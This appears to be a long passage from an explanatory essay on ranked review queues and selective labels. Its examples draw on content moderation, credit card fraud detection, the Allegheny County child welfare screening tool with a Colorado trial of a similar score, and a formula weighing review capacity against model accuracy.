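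Suppose that ten of the platform's 1,000 daily reports concern threats in a new slang, and that the model ranks them around 600th. After a month, reviewers have labelled 3,000 posts, including none of the 300 slang threats. Engineers retrain the model on these labels, but it learns nothing about the slang and keeps ranking the threats around 600th. If the platform counts reports closed without review as harmless, the model is also trained on 300 threats mislabelled as harmless and ranks the slang even lower.

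*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this can go as far as the model's own range allows, even if the population never changes. In the paper's example, adapted here to a review queue, every case is harmful. Nine in ten cases belong to group A and one in ten to group B. The model has a single weight, which can range from zero to some maximum. At zero, the model gives every case a 50% chance of being harmful. Raising the weight raises the scores of group B and lowers those of group A. Reviewers see only cases that score at least 50%, so at any weight above zero they see only group B.

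If the engineers had labels for everyone, the best weight would be zero, because any increase worsens the scores of nine cases for every one it improves. But all their labels are "harmful" and come from group B, so a single retraining raises the weight to its maximum. If that maximum is 3, the model gives group B a 95% chance of being harmful and group A a 5% chance, although group A contains 90% of the harm. The researchers built this example to establish the worst possible result, so it can't be used to estimate the usual size of the error, but it does show that regular retraining alone doesn't protect against it.

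Selective labels can also mislead anyone who tests a model. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that when labels are missing systematically, the relationship between a case's features and its outcome can appear to have changed when it hasn't. An analyst might then attribute the apparent change to new user behaviour when the review process caused it.

### What fraud investigators' labels teach a model

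Credit card fraud provides evidence from real data, because cardholders report some of the frauds that investigators miss. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that each alert both starts an investigation and produces a label.

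In the experiments, the other payments counted as genuine if no one had disputed them after an assumed delay of 7 or 15 days. Real delays can be longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Until the labels arrive, a bank can detect that payments have changed, but not that its model has begun to miss more fraud.

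Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model only on payments that investigators had recently checked and another only on older payments with delayed labels. The first model was better than the second at choosing the day's most suspicious payments, but it was by far the worst of all the models they tested at ranking all the payments. It was trained mostly on payments that had already looked suspicious, so it had little information about ordinary ones. A bank that tracked only the precision of its daily alerts would miss this weakness.

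The researchers averaged the two models' scores, which produced more precise alerts than training one model on all the labels together. But the average ranked the whole stream significantly worse than an imaginary model trained on correct labels for every recent payment. No bank could train such a model, but the comparison suggests how much the missing labels worsen the ranking.

They also tried a standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to training cases that had little chance of selection. The weight is the overall chance of selection divided by the chance for that case. If investigators check 1% of payments, a payment they were certain to check gets a weight of 0.01, and one that had a 0.1% chance gets a weight of 10. This worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500. With investigators' labels, it made the alerts less precise, because the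 payments most likely to be selected are also the most likely to be frauds, so the correction gave the frauds the least weight. A strict cutoff adds another difficulty, because payments below it have no chance of selection, so there are no labelled examples of them to weight more heavily.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest keeping the unread cases in the training data and assigning each one a range of possible probabilities instead of a label. They then train the model against a pessimistic estimate of its errors within those ranges. They prove a limit on how far one round of this training can end from the model that full labels would have produced. For a common type of model, the limit is proportional to the average width of the ranges across all cases, with reviewed cases counting as zero. If 90% of cases are unread and nothing is known about them, each of their ranges runs from 0 to 1 and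 the average width is 0.9. If the organisation could establish that no kind of unread case is harmful more than 5% of the time, the average would fall to 0.045, making the limit 20 times tighter. In a simulation of lending, the method came close to the results of training with every label. It still requires some outside knowledge of the unread cases, and the most direct way to get that is to examine a few of them.

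### Counting misses with a random sample

Banks can learn about some of the fraud they missed by waiting for customers to notice it on their monthly statements. In an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators check 100 cards and find 40 compromised ones, and it later emerges that 50 were compromised that day. Recall at capacity is therefore 80%, or less if some victims never noticed. Nothing similar prompts the target of an unread threat to complain to a platform, so the platform has to look for missed threats itself.

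Suppose an organisation has 100,000 unread cases and draws 1,000 at random, and reviewers find that 5 are harmful. The best estimate is that about 500 of the unread cases are harmful, but with so few finds, the 95% range runs from roughly 160 to 1,170. If the true total were 160, a sample of this size would contain 5 or more harmful cases about one time in 40, and if it were 1,170, the sample would contain 5 or fewer about one time in 40. A larger sample narrows the range. Finding 20 harmful cases in 4,000 also suggests a total of 500, but with a range of about 305 to 770. If reviewers found none in a sample of 1,000, there could still be about 300 harmful cases among the 100,000.

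The estimate also gives recall at capacity. If the reviewed part of the same queue contained 1,500 harmful cases, recall is about 75%, though given the range for the misses it could be anywhere from 56% to 90%. Even that wide range would distinguish this queue from the Rwandan system described earlier, where recall was about 4%.

When harm is rare, reviewers' false finds can outnumber the real ones. If a sample of 1,000 contains 5 harmful cases and reviewers wrongly judge 1% of the harmless cases to be harmful, they will produce about 10 false finds, twice the number of real ones. Each find therefore needs an independent check. Mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary queue without showing their scores also helps, since a reviewer who knows that a case ranked 700th may expect to find nothing wrong with it.

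To find out how many justified reports went unread, a platform has to draw its sample from the reports. Meta's prevalence figures instead estimate how much of the content people view breaks the rules, so a post with a million views counts a thousand times as much as a post with a thousand. This is a fair measure of what users encounter, but it gives little weight to posts with few views, which a ranking by views also neglects.

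Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect fraud investigators to ignore requests to check payments chosen only for the information they would provide, though U.S. Bank's investigators worked cases from below the alert threshold for about five years. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also point out that every such check takes the place of a riskier one. In the platform example, 900 reports go unread each day, so 100,000 accumulate in about 111 days, and a sample of 1,000 would take nine reviews a day. Those reviews would replace the ones at ranks 92 to 100, where perhaps one or two posts are harmful, so the platform would catch 25 or 26 harmful posts a day instead of 27.

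### Near the line and far below it

A sample from just below the cutoff, like U.S. Bank's, gives a poor estimate of the total number of misses. In the platform example, 10 of the 100 posts at ranks 101 to 200 are harmful. Applying that rate to all 900 unread posts would give an estimate of 90 misses a day, when the actual number is 20. Such a sample can also lead to an underestimate, because it would contain none of the slang threats at rank 600.

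An organisation can estimate its total misses, and still learn whether extra staff would be worthwhile, by sampling cases near the cutoff at a higher rate than cases far below it. Over 100 days, the platform leaves 10,000 reports unread at ranks 101 to 200 and 80,000 at ranks 201 to 1,000. Suppose it reviews 500 from each group and finds 50 harmful posts in the first and 6 in the second. Each harmful post found in the first sample represents 20 misses, for an estimate of 1,000, and each one in the second represents 160, for an estimate of 960. The total of 1,960 is close to the true figure of 2,000, but the estimate of 960 rests on only six finds and could easily be half or double the real number for that group.

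These two numbers would largely settle the dispute over who decides. If both were close to zero, the triage view would be right about that queue. Otherwise, misses just below the cutoff would suggest that the review budget was responsible, while misses far below it would suggest that the model was.

### Reserving a few reviews for learning

A random sample spends most of its reviews on cases that turn out to be harmless. Lykouris and Weng propose a more selective way to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, as part of the congestion-aware rule described earlier. They divide posts into kinds according to features that software can read, and harm is again negative for posts worth keeping. When the average harm of each kind is known, the method has four steps:

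1. Software makes a provisional decision. It removes a post if the average harm of its kind is above zero and otherwise leaves it up.
2. It estimates what a mistake would cost. This is the expected loss per period from the provisional decision, *r*, multiplied by the number of periods in which people will view the post, *ℓ*.
3. It sends the post to the review queue if *β* × *r* × *ℓ* is at least as large as the number of posts of the same kind already waiting. The constant *β* determines how long the lines may grow.
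4. A free reviewer takes the oldest post from the kind with the longest line, after an adjustment for how quickly reviewers can judge each kind.

In one of their simulations, a text post stays in view for 10,000 periods and is equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good in each. Whatever the software decides, the expected loss is 0.5 per period. Multiplying 10,000 periods by this loss and by *β*, which is about 0.007, gives 35, so text posts join the queue until 36 are waiting. After that, new ones go without review until the queue gets shorter.

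In practice nobody knows *r*, so the software has to estimate it from posts that people have reviewed. A common approach in machine learning, called optimism, is to assume that an unfamiliar option is as valuable as the evidence allows. If the assumption is wrong, trying the option produces the data that correct it. The margin that Meta's calibration adds for little-tested classifiers works this way, and Lykouris and Weng describe that system as similar to the optimistic rule they criticise.

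Their simulation shows how optimism can fail. Only text posts arrive for the first 5,000 periods, and then videos start arriving too. A video stays in view for 1,000 periods, and 95% of videos are harmful, but the software has no data on them. The most optimistic value it can give *r* is 1, so the product for a video is 7, and the line of videos never grows beyond 8. The line of text posts is always longer, so the reviewer always takes a text post. About 38,000 videos arrive over the rest of the simulation, and nobody reviews any of them. With no data, the software estimates their average harm at zero and leaves them all up.

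Optimism fails here because it counts only a review's benefit to the post under review, while a first review of a video would also improve the decision on every later video. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue to collect labels. The software keeps a range of plausible values for the average harm of each kind of post. If the range extends clearly to both sides of zero, the software can't determine whether to remove that kind or leave it up, and it places the next such post in the label queue. Reviewers take that post first, but the queue holds only one post at a time, so it can't use up all their time. By the researchers' formula for the range, fewer than 100 reviewed videos would be enough to establish that videos are mostly harmful. In the simulation, the software established this early and began removing them.

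The label queue matters most when videos stay in view for an intermediate time. If they stay in view very briefly, misjudging them does little harm. If they stay in view for almost as long as text posts, the optimistic rule sends enough of them to reviewers to learn without the label queue.

The method also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the harmfulness of each kind of post stays the same over time. The second assumption is a serious problem for moderation, because people invent new slang and new ways to evade the rules. The software may group a threat in new slang with ordinary arguments, which reviewers have found harmless thousands of times. The range for that kind of post no longer includes zero, so the label queue will not select another example. A random sample would eventually include one, because it doesn't depend on the software's uncertainty.

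Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed share of reviewers for labelling, because it wastes review capacity when reports surge. A sample intended for measurement can avoid most of that waste. The platform can draw cases every day, keep copies, and review them when fewer reports are coming in, because a delay of a few days does not change the count. Any harmful post in the sample stays up in the meantime, as it would have if it had not been sampled.

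## Whether hotline workers correct the ranking: evidence from child welfare

The triage view would be much stronger if people regularly noticed when a ranking was wrong. Child welfare hotlines offer a test, because a worker considers every call and researchers can compare the score with the worker's decision. Most of this research comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and was the first place to score hotline calls with a predictive model.

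### The Allegheny tool and its two defaults

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Staff use it for reports of neglect, truancy, parents' drug use and similar risks, which the county may investigate or dismiss. (State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse.) For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child removed from home within two years. It draws on county records about the whole household, such as earlier reports to child welfare and time in jail. The screener, who gathers the facts and recommends what to do, sees only the highest of the children's scores, on a scale from 1 to 20.

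The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a repeat report does not necessarily mean serious abuse or neglect. But removal rarely happens unless officials look into a family, so selective labels affect this model as well.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs the hotline, described two defaults in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older, it preselects no investigation. In both cases the screener sees a label, "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol", instead of the score, and a supervisor can override the default. For all other calls, the screener sees the score and the software sets no default.

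These thresholds are based on scores, so they don't change when the hotline is busy, but the county has changed them by policy. The low-risk default began in November 2018. It first covered scores up to 10 in households where every child was at least 12, and the county widened it to the present limits in October 2019. Accounts differ on whether overriding it requires a supervisor. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) reports that a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high-risk call but not to investigate a low-risk one. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes a supervisor's override in both directions.

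As of October 2026, the department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as in use. It gives no thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 defaults still apply. It also describes the score as the likelihood of "experiencing harm" within two years, which is broader than the court-ordered removal the model was built to predict.

### Decisions before the tool

Before August 2016, screeners could look up the same records but had little guidance on how to use them. They also didn't learn what happened to the families they sent for investigation or turned away, so they had little chance to improve. According to the county's 2024 review, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

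Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found different figures for the same hotline when they calculated the scores that calls from January 2015 to July 2016 would have received. Staff had investigated 31% of the children who would have fallen under the low-risk default and dismissed reports on 49% of those who would have fallen under the high-risk one. The county's review doesn't define its lowest-risk and highest-risk groups or give a period, which may explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the old decisions followed the score only loosely. Those decisions may still have been sound, because a screener also hears what the caller says about the child today.

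### How often staff override each default

Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff agreed with the investigate default in 61% of the calls that carried it, and so overrode it in 39%, according to a footnote in the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Some of those overrides may reflect a separate practice, since until September 2017 the county usually dismissed new reports about families whose cases were already open.

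The 2023 evaluation lets readers compare the two defaults because its later column starts in late October 2019, when the wider low-risk default took effect. The evaluation counts children rather than calls.

| Group by score | Investigated, 2015–16 (no tool) | Investigated, from October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk default | 31% | 19% |
| Other low scores | 36% | 27% |
| Medium scores | 47% | 40% |
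| Other high scores | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk default | 51% | 82% |
| All children | 45% | 50% |

At first sight, staff override the two defaults about equally often. They investigated 339 of the 1,741 children under the low-risk default (19%) and dismissed the reports on 928 of the 5,113 under the high-risk default (18%).

But these counts include families with open cases, who accounted for 15% of the children. Since July 2019, the county has investigated nearly all new reports about these families as a matter of policy. Such an investigation looks like an override if the score is low and like agreement if the score is high. Excluding these families would therefore lower the override rate for low-risk children and raise it for high-risk children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince don't report how many were in each group. If they made up 5% of the low-risk children and 25% of the high-risk children,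 and the county investigated them all, the override rates without them would be about 15% and 24%. Staff probably override the do-not-investigate default less often than the investigate default, even though the only obvious reason for them to keep it is the extra work of an investigation.

Staff also seem to have grown more likely to follow the default to investigate. A study that excluded open cases, described below, found that they overrode the default 34% of the time in 2016 and 2017. It seems unlikely that the rate stayed that high after October 2019, because the high-risk group would then have had to contain nearly four-fifths of all the children in open cases, although it held only a quarter of children overall. The county had meanwhile replaced the numeric score with a label, so a screener who sees "high-risk protocol" can't tell a score of 18 from a score of 20.

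### When the software showed the wrong score

A fault in the tool's first months produced the best evidence that workers can correct a score. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the software miscalculated some of the score's inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the score screeners saw with the one they should have seen. Their sample of 11,802 reports excluded those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

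Calls with the same displayed score had different chances of investigation, so the screeners were not simply following the display. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. When investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Calls that should have defaulted to investigation were investigated about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct.

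Workers were not as good at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that defaulted to investigation, and 57% of those that did so only because of the fault. Below the very top of the scale, they treated an inflated score much like a correct score of the same size.

Screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing any fault. They had the caller's account and could open the original records, which still held the correct history. Most had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well.

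The timing matters even more for low-ranked cases. The data end in December 2017, eleven months before the county introduced the low-risk default. A screener who saw a misleadingly low score in 2017 had to decide how to handle the call. After November 2018, the same score could come with a preselected answer. The study therefore shows that workers could override scores that were too low, but not that they would do so against a default.

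### What screeners said about disagreeing

Interviews help explain why someone might leave a default unchanged. For a 2022 study, Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed Allegheny screeners. By the county's account of their results, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt the county discounted their feedback. They didn't know which records the model used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different information to find out. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) adds that the screeners considered the tool unreliable because it sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and that they made a collaborative game of working out how it behaved.

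*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) summarises the same research as finding that screeners relied more on their understanding of the family's situation than on the predicted risk. A screener wants to know whether a child is safe given what the caller has just reported, whereas the model estimates how likely a court is to remove the child within the next two years. An override can therefore be right even when the score is accurate.

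In an earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), which the county also summarises, screeners rated each case from 1 to 3 for risk and again for the severity of the threat to the child. Their decisions followed the product of these two ratings more closely than they followed the tool's score. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default decisions to investigate.

The county concludes from this research that its staff use the tool with caution. It has an interest in that conclusion and in the 2019 summary, which it also wrote. The interviews could also support a less favorable reading, that experienced staff resist the score in cases they feel strongly about and accept it in the rest because disagreeing takes time.

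### What happened to the children whose reports the county dismissed

The county hired researchers at Stanford University to study whether overrides improve the choice of families to investigate. Their first evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018.

The tool changed which children the county investigated without much increasing the number. More of the investigated children turned out to need further help. Investigators don't see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly. But children whose reports the county dismissed were no less likely than before to be reported again within two months. Those aged 4 to 6 were slightly more likely to be, possibly because the county had stopped making routine home visits to that age group at the same time. *Impact Evaluation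 of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) also compared the 11 screeners who had handled many calls both before and after the tool was introduced. It found no significant change in how consistent they were with one another, though only a large change would have been detectable with so few people.

The second evaluation followed children for 180 days and found better results for dismissed reports. After adjusting for differences between the two groups of children, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that the chance of a new report that led to services fell from 6.5% to 3.8%. They call the overall improvement modest and caution that the comparison spans a gap of about three years, which included several policy changes and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

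Their tables also give a rough idea of what each default leaves undone:

- Of the 1,402 children whose reports staff dismissed in line with the low-risk default, courts removed 0.3%, or about four, within 180 days.
- Of the 928 whose reports staff dismissed against the high-risk default, courts removed 2.8%, or about 26.
- Of the 4,185 high-risk children whom the county did investigate, courts removed 9.3%.

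Staff who overrode the high-risk default therefore seem to have chosen families in less danger than the rest of the high-risk group. The low-risk default also looks fairly safe by this measure. But an investigation is the usual route to a removal, so dismissing a report makes a removal less likely whether or not the child is safe. To count fairly what the low-risk default misses, the county would have to investigate a random sample of the calls that fall under it.

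### A randomized trial in Colorado

Before-and-after comparisons can't separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes made around the same time. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, identified in Allegheny's review as Larimer County. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decide which families to investigate. The software showed the team a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of households and no score for the rest. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

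The Colorado score came with no default and left out the current allegation. It summarised the family's past contact with child welfare, almost all of which the workers could have looked up themselves. A child with a score of 20 had a 48% chance of removal within two years, one with a score of 15 had a 14% chance, and one with a score of 1 had less than a 0.5% chance. The model ranked a child whom a court would later remove above one whom it would not about 76% of the time, compared with 72% for Allegheny's tool.

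Grimon and Mills measured outcomes using hospital records, which were not available to the model or the workers. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the group without scores. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with maltreatment was also lower, with slightly stronger evidence (about 5%).

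The number of investigations did not change, and with or without the score, a child at the top of the scale was about as likely to get a visit as one at the bottom. With the score, workers instead chose better among children with similar scores. When the team had seen a score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it had not, and children whose reports the team dismissed went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits.

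The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When a score was available, workers wrote more often about custody, siblings and new developments in a family's circumstances. They may have had more attention left for the current report because the score already summed up the family's history. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

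This is encouraging for people and models working together, but less so for ranked queues. The score helped by informing workers about calls they were going to discuss anyway. If the county had used it to choose which calls they discussed, it could not have helped in this way. Grimon and Mills could not lawfully test a system without people, so they estimated how one would have done. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and better than they would have under a rule requiring investigation above a certain score. Allegheny's high-risk default is a weaker version of such a rule.

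### Racial disparity with and without overrides

About half of the Allegheny reports concern a Black child, in a county where 13% of people are Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared how often the county investigated reports about Black and white children before and after it introduced the tool in August 2016, using about 91,000 reports that it was free to dismiss. Before the tool, the rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports involving a Black child. Afterwards, the gap was 2.0 points, or 19%, smaller. Among reports with the same score and similar circumstances, the gap was 5.9 points before the tool and shrank by 2.7 points, or 46%.

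The largest change came at the top of the scale, where a gap of 10.6 points almost disappeared, mostly because the county began to investigate more high-scoring white families rather than fewer Black families. The method assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the tool, and earlier trends give no obvious reason to doubt that. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. The researchers decline to say whether the smaller gap made children better off.

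In the Stanford figures, whether the gap between Black and white children shrank or grew depends on the adjustments. After Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for the score and other characteristics, the gap fell from 5.0 percentage points to 3.4, a change too small to rule out chance. In the raw figures, it doubled from 7 points to 14, as the share of Black children whom the county investigated rose from 49% to 57% and the share of white children rose from 42% to 43%. The most likely reason is that more Black children had scores high enough for the investigate default, although the new policy on open cases may also have contributed. The county's 2024 review cites only the adjusted figure, as a 32% reduction.

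The adjusted figure is the right one if children with equal scores are at equal risk. They may not be, because the score rests on records of past investigations. If the county used to investigate Black families too readily, their scores are too high, and comparing children with equal scores hides part of the disparity. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research that makes this objection to the Allegheny tool in particular.

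Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had followed the tool in every case. Both 2023 papers on child welfare report that Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding its mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the tool was not designed to work without people.

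The two findings are compatible, because workers using the tool may treat Black and white families more evenly than workers did before it and more evenly than the tool would alone. If so, the overrides help explain the smaller gap the county reports, and a county that discouraged overrides could lose some of the benefit.

The Colorado trial's results point in the same direction, but the evidence is thin. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. The difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in children's health also narrowed, though not by enough to rule out chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that narrowing as highly significant, but Grimon and Mills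 have since traced the apparent significance to an error in how their statistical software ran the test. Allegheny's 2024 review, written before the correction, cites the earlier version's figure of a 56% narrowing in the racial gap in injury admissions.

The public debate over these tools has been sharper than the academic one. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, and Oregon dropped its tool in 2022 after concerns about its effect on Black families. That year the Associated Press examined how the Allegheny tool affected racial disparity. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that several points in the article were inaccurate. It had responded similarly to the writer Virginia Eubanks in 2018. In its 2024 review, the county also responds to a study by Stapleton and colleagues,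 who held discussion groups with 35 parents, social workers, lawyers and others. Participants feared that such tools would widen surveillance and perpetuate racism. The county considers these fears unjustified and notes that nobody had shown the participants the evidence that racial gaps had narrowed. That evidence rebuts the claim that the tool worsened disparities, at least on the adjusted figures, but it doesn't address the objection of parents who think the county was investigating too many Black families to begin with.

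### Whether caseloads move the line

Hotline workers' decisions appear to depend partly on how busy the investigators are. The share of reports that Allegheny investigated stayed at about 45% when the tool was introduced, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency investigating as many cases as its resources allow. Earlier, according to the county's 2019 summary, a change in state law at the start of 2015 brought in many more reports, and the share investigated began to fall. In Colorado, the score changed which families got a visit but not how many, and Grimon and Mills suggest that money, time and legal requirements left little room for the number to change.

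When the number of investigations is roughly fixed, investigating some families by default leaves fewer investigations for everyone else. By a rough calculation from the table, if the county had kept to its 2015–16 rates, it would have investigated about 2,600 of the 5,113 high-risk children after October 2019. It investigated 4,185, or nearly 1,600 more. In the low-risk, low and medium groups combined, it investigated about 700 fewer than it would have at the old rates. The policy on open cases accounts for some of the increase, and the total number of investigations also grew. Still, a family with a medium score, to which no default applied, was less likely to be visited than before. The score thresholds do not change with capacity, so a shortage affects the calls that score between them.

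Grimon and Mills looked for a similar effect in their trial. If better decisions about families with scores used up the day's capacity for investigations, families without scores should have fared worse on days when many other families had them. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. A more direct test would compare decisions on similar calls when investigators had heavy caseloads and when they had light ones.

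Screeners' time can also run short. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince mention that at busy times the Allegheny intake office informally sorted incoming reports by how severe they first seemed. This gave the hotline something like a ranked queue of its own, based on a person's first impression instead of the model's score. In 2018 the county brought in data entry specialists to keep up, and in 2019 it tried to produce scores sooner because staff were likely to dismiss some reports before the score was ready. In Colorado, some calls went to an overflow meeting where workers didn't consult the tool, and Grimon and Mills excluded the 544 children in those calls from their results.

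### Overrides need someone to hear the call

In these studies, every worker who overrode a score knew what the caller had said and had records to check. In Colorado, workers could also discuss those records with several colleagues. Allegheny's department says it makes more than 80 such decisions a day, few enough for its staff to consider them all. A platform can copy the score, the labels and the right to override, but it receives too many reports for people to read every one.

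The low-risk default shows how much depends on staff considering each call. It closes a call unless someone steps in, just as a platform closes a report that has waited for 48 hours, but staff still investigated 339 children whom it covered. If the county saved time by letting the software dismiss low-risk calls before anyone considered them, those children would get a visit only if their families already had an open case or somebody called about them again. The score would be just as accurate, and the supervisor would still have the authority to overrule it.

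## Whether more reviewers or a better model finds more

To catch more of the cases it misses, an organisation must either review more cases or rank them better. If a small gain in accuracy would lift many missed cases above the cutoff, the model deserves most of the scrutiny, but if a few more reviewers would reach more of them, the budget is the more important decision. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) sets out a way to compare the two. The paper is about public agencies looking for people who need help, but the calculation works for any ranked queue.

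### Putting staff and accuracy in one formula

The calculation needs three numbers:

- *α* is review capacity as a share of all cases.
- *β* is the share of people in need, meaning those with the worst outcomes (the lowest incomes, for example).
- *R²* is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. At 0, the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and at 1 it is always right.

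The value of the system, *V*, is the fraction of people in need whom staff review, which is recall at capacity under another name. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that outcomes and the model's errors both follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) and that the errors don't depend on the prediction. Then:

V(α, β, R²) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share α of people below it. Φ₂ is the chance that two bell-curve quantities with a correlation of √R² both fall below their cutoffs. Here, it is the chance that a person's predicted outcome is bad enough to get a review and their true outcome is bad enough to count as need. Dividing by β converts this from a share of the whole population to a share of those in need.

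Suppose an agency has 10,000 jobseekers, can interview 2,000 of them (α = 0.2) and wants to reach the 2,000 who are worst off (β = 0.2). Interviewing at random would reach 400 of them. With a model that explains 25% of the variation, V is 0.436, so the agency reaches about 872.

If it interviews another 100 people, one more point of capacity, it reaches about 31 more of those in need. If it instead raises R² from 0.25 to 0.26 and keeps the same number of interviews, it reaches about 11 more. The prediction-access ratio (PAR) divides the first gain by the second:

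PAR = [V(α + Δ, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R² + Δ) − V(α, β, R²)]

Here Δ is one percentage point and the ratio is about 2.7. A ratio above 1 means that reviewers find more with the added capacity than with the added accuracy. Larger steps give a similar result. Doubling the interviews to 4,000 would raise V to 69%, while increasing R² by 20 points to 0.45 would raise V to only 54%.

For very small steps, each gain per unit has an exact formula:

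Capacity: (1/β) × Φ((Φ⁻¹(β) − √R² × Φ⁻¹(α)) / √(1 − R²))

Accuracy: φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / (2β√R²)

In the capacity formula, the Φ term is the chance that a person exactly at the cutoff is in need, which is 31% in the example. Below-threshold testing estimates the same quantity. In the accuracy formula, φ₂ is the density of people close to both cutoffs.

### The first and last stretch of accuracy

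The answer changes with the quality of the model. These figures come from the same formula, with capacity and need both at 20%:

| Variation explained | Share of those in need reviewed | Gain from one more point of capacity | Gain from one more point of R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 25% | 44% | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 57% | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 99% | 94% | 2.1 points | 5.6 points |

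Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that this pattern is general and call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". The first point of R² raises recall so much because recall depends on the correlation, which is the square root of R². Raising R² from 0 to 1% raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1. The last point matters when capacity exactly equals need, because every remaining error then gives a place to someone who doesn't need it instead of someone who does.

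Between those extremes, adding capacity finds more than improving the model. The researchers prove that the ratio for small steps is at least 1 when the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, between 3% and 50% of people are in need, and capacity is no larger than need. This also holds for capacity up to 50% if at least 15% of people are in need and the model explains between 20% and 50% of the variation. They place most current systems in this range, with models that explain about 20%. The platform with 1,000 reports falls outside both ranges because it reviews 10% of reports to find a problem present in 5% of them, but a bell-curve model with the same 60% recall gives a ratio between 3 and 4.

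### German jobseekers

To check whether the result holds in real data, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used a 2% sample of German labour market records. The sample covered 274,515 people and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days a new jobseeker would stay unemployed, and tested it on spells that began in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long spells lasted.

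About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An agency that reviewed the top 10% of the ranking would have reached 28% of these cases, and one that reviewed the top 25% would have reached 56%. To reach three-quarters, it would have had to review roughly 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share who became long-term unemployed.

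The researchers then compared a 10-point increase in capacity with a 10-point increase in R². With their model, the agency found more by adding capacity, even when it could already review a fairly large share of jobseekers. With a random ordering, it found more by improving R² once it could review at least 10% of jobseekers.

They simulated the gain in accuracy by moving every prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards the truth. Real improvements help some predictions more than others. In a moderation queue, engineers might teach a model one new slang term, which could move a group of threats from around rank 600 into the top 100 while barely changing R². The bell-curve formula doesn't account for such groups, so it probably understates what a targeted improvement can do.

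Comparing two real models avoids that problem. A decision tree only four questions deep explained about 5 percentage points less of the variation than the full model, and its recall was 1% to 8% lower. The agency could make up for the lower recall by reviewing more people, and it might prefer to do so because caseworkers can understand the tree.

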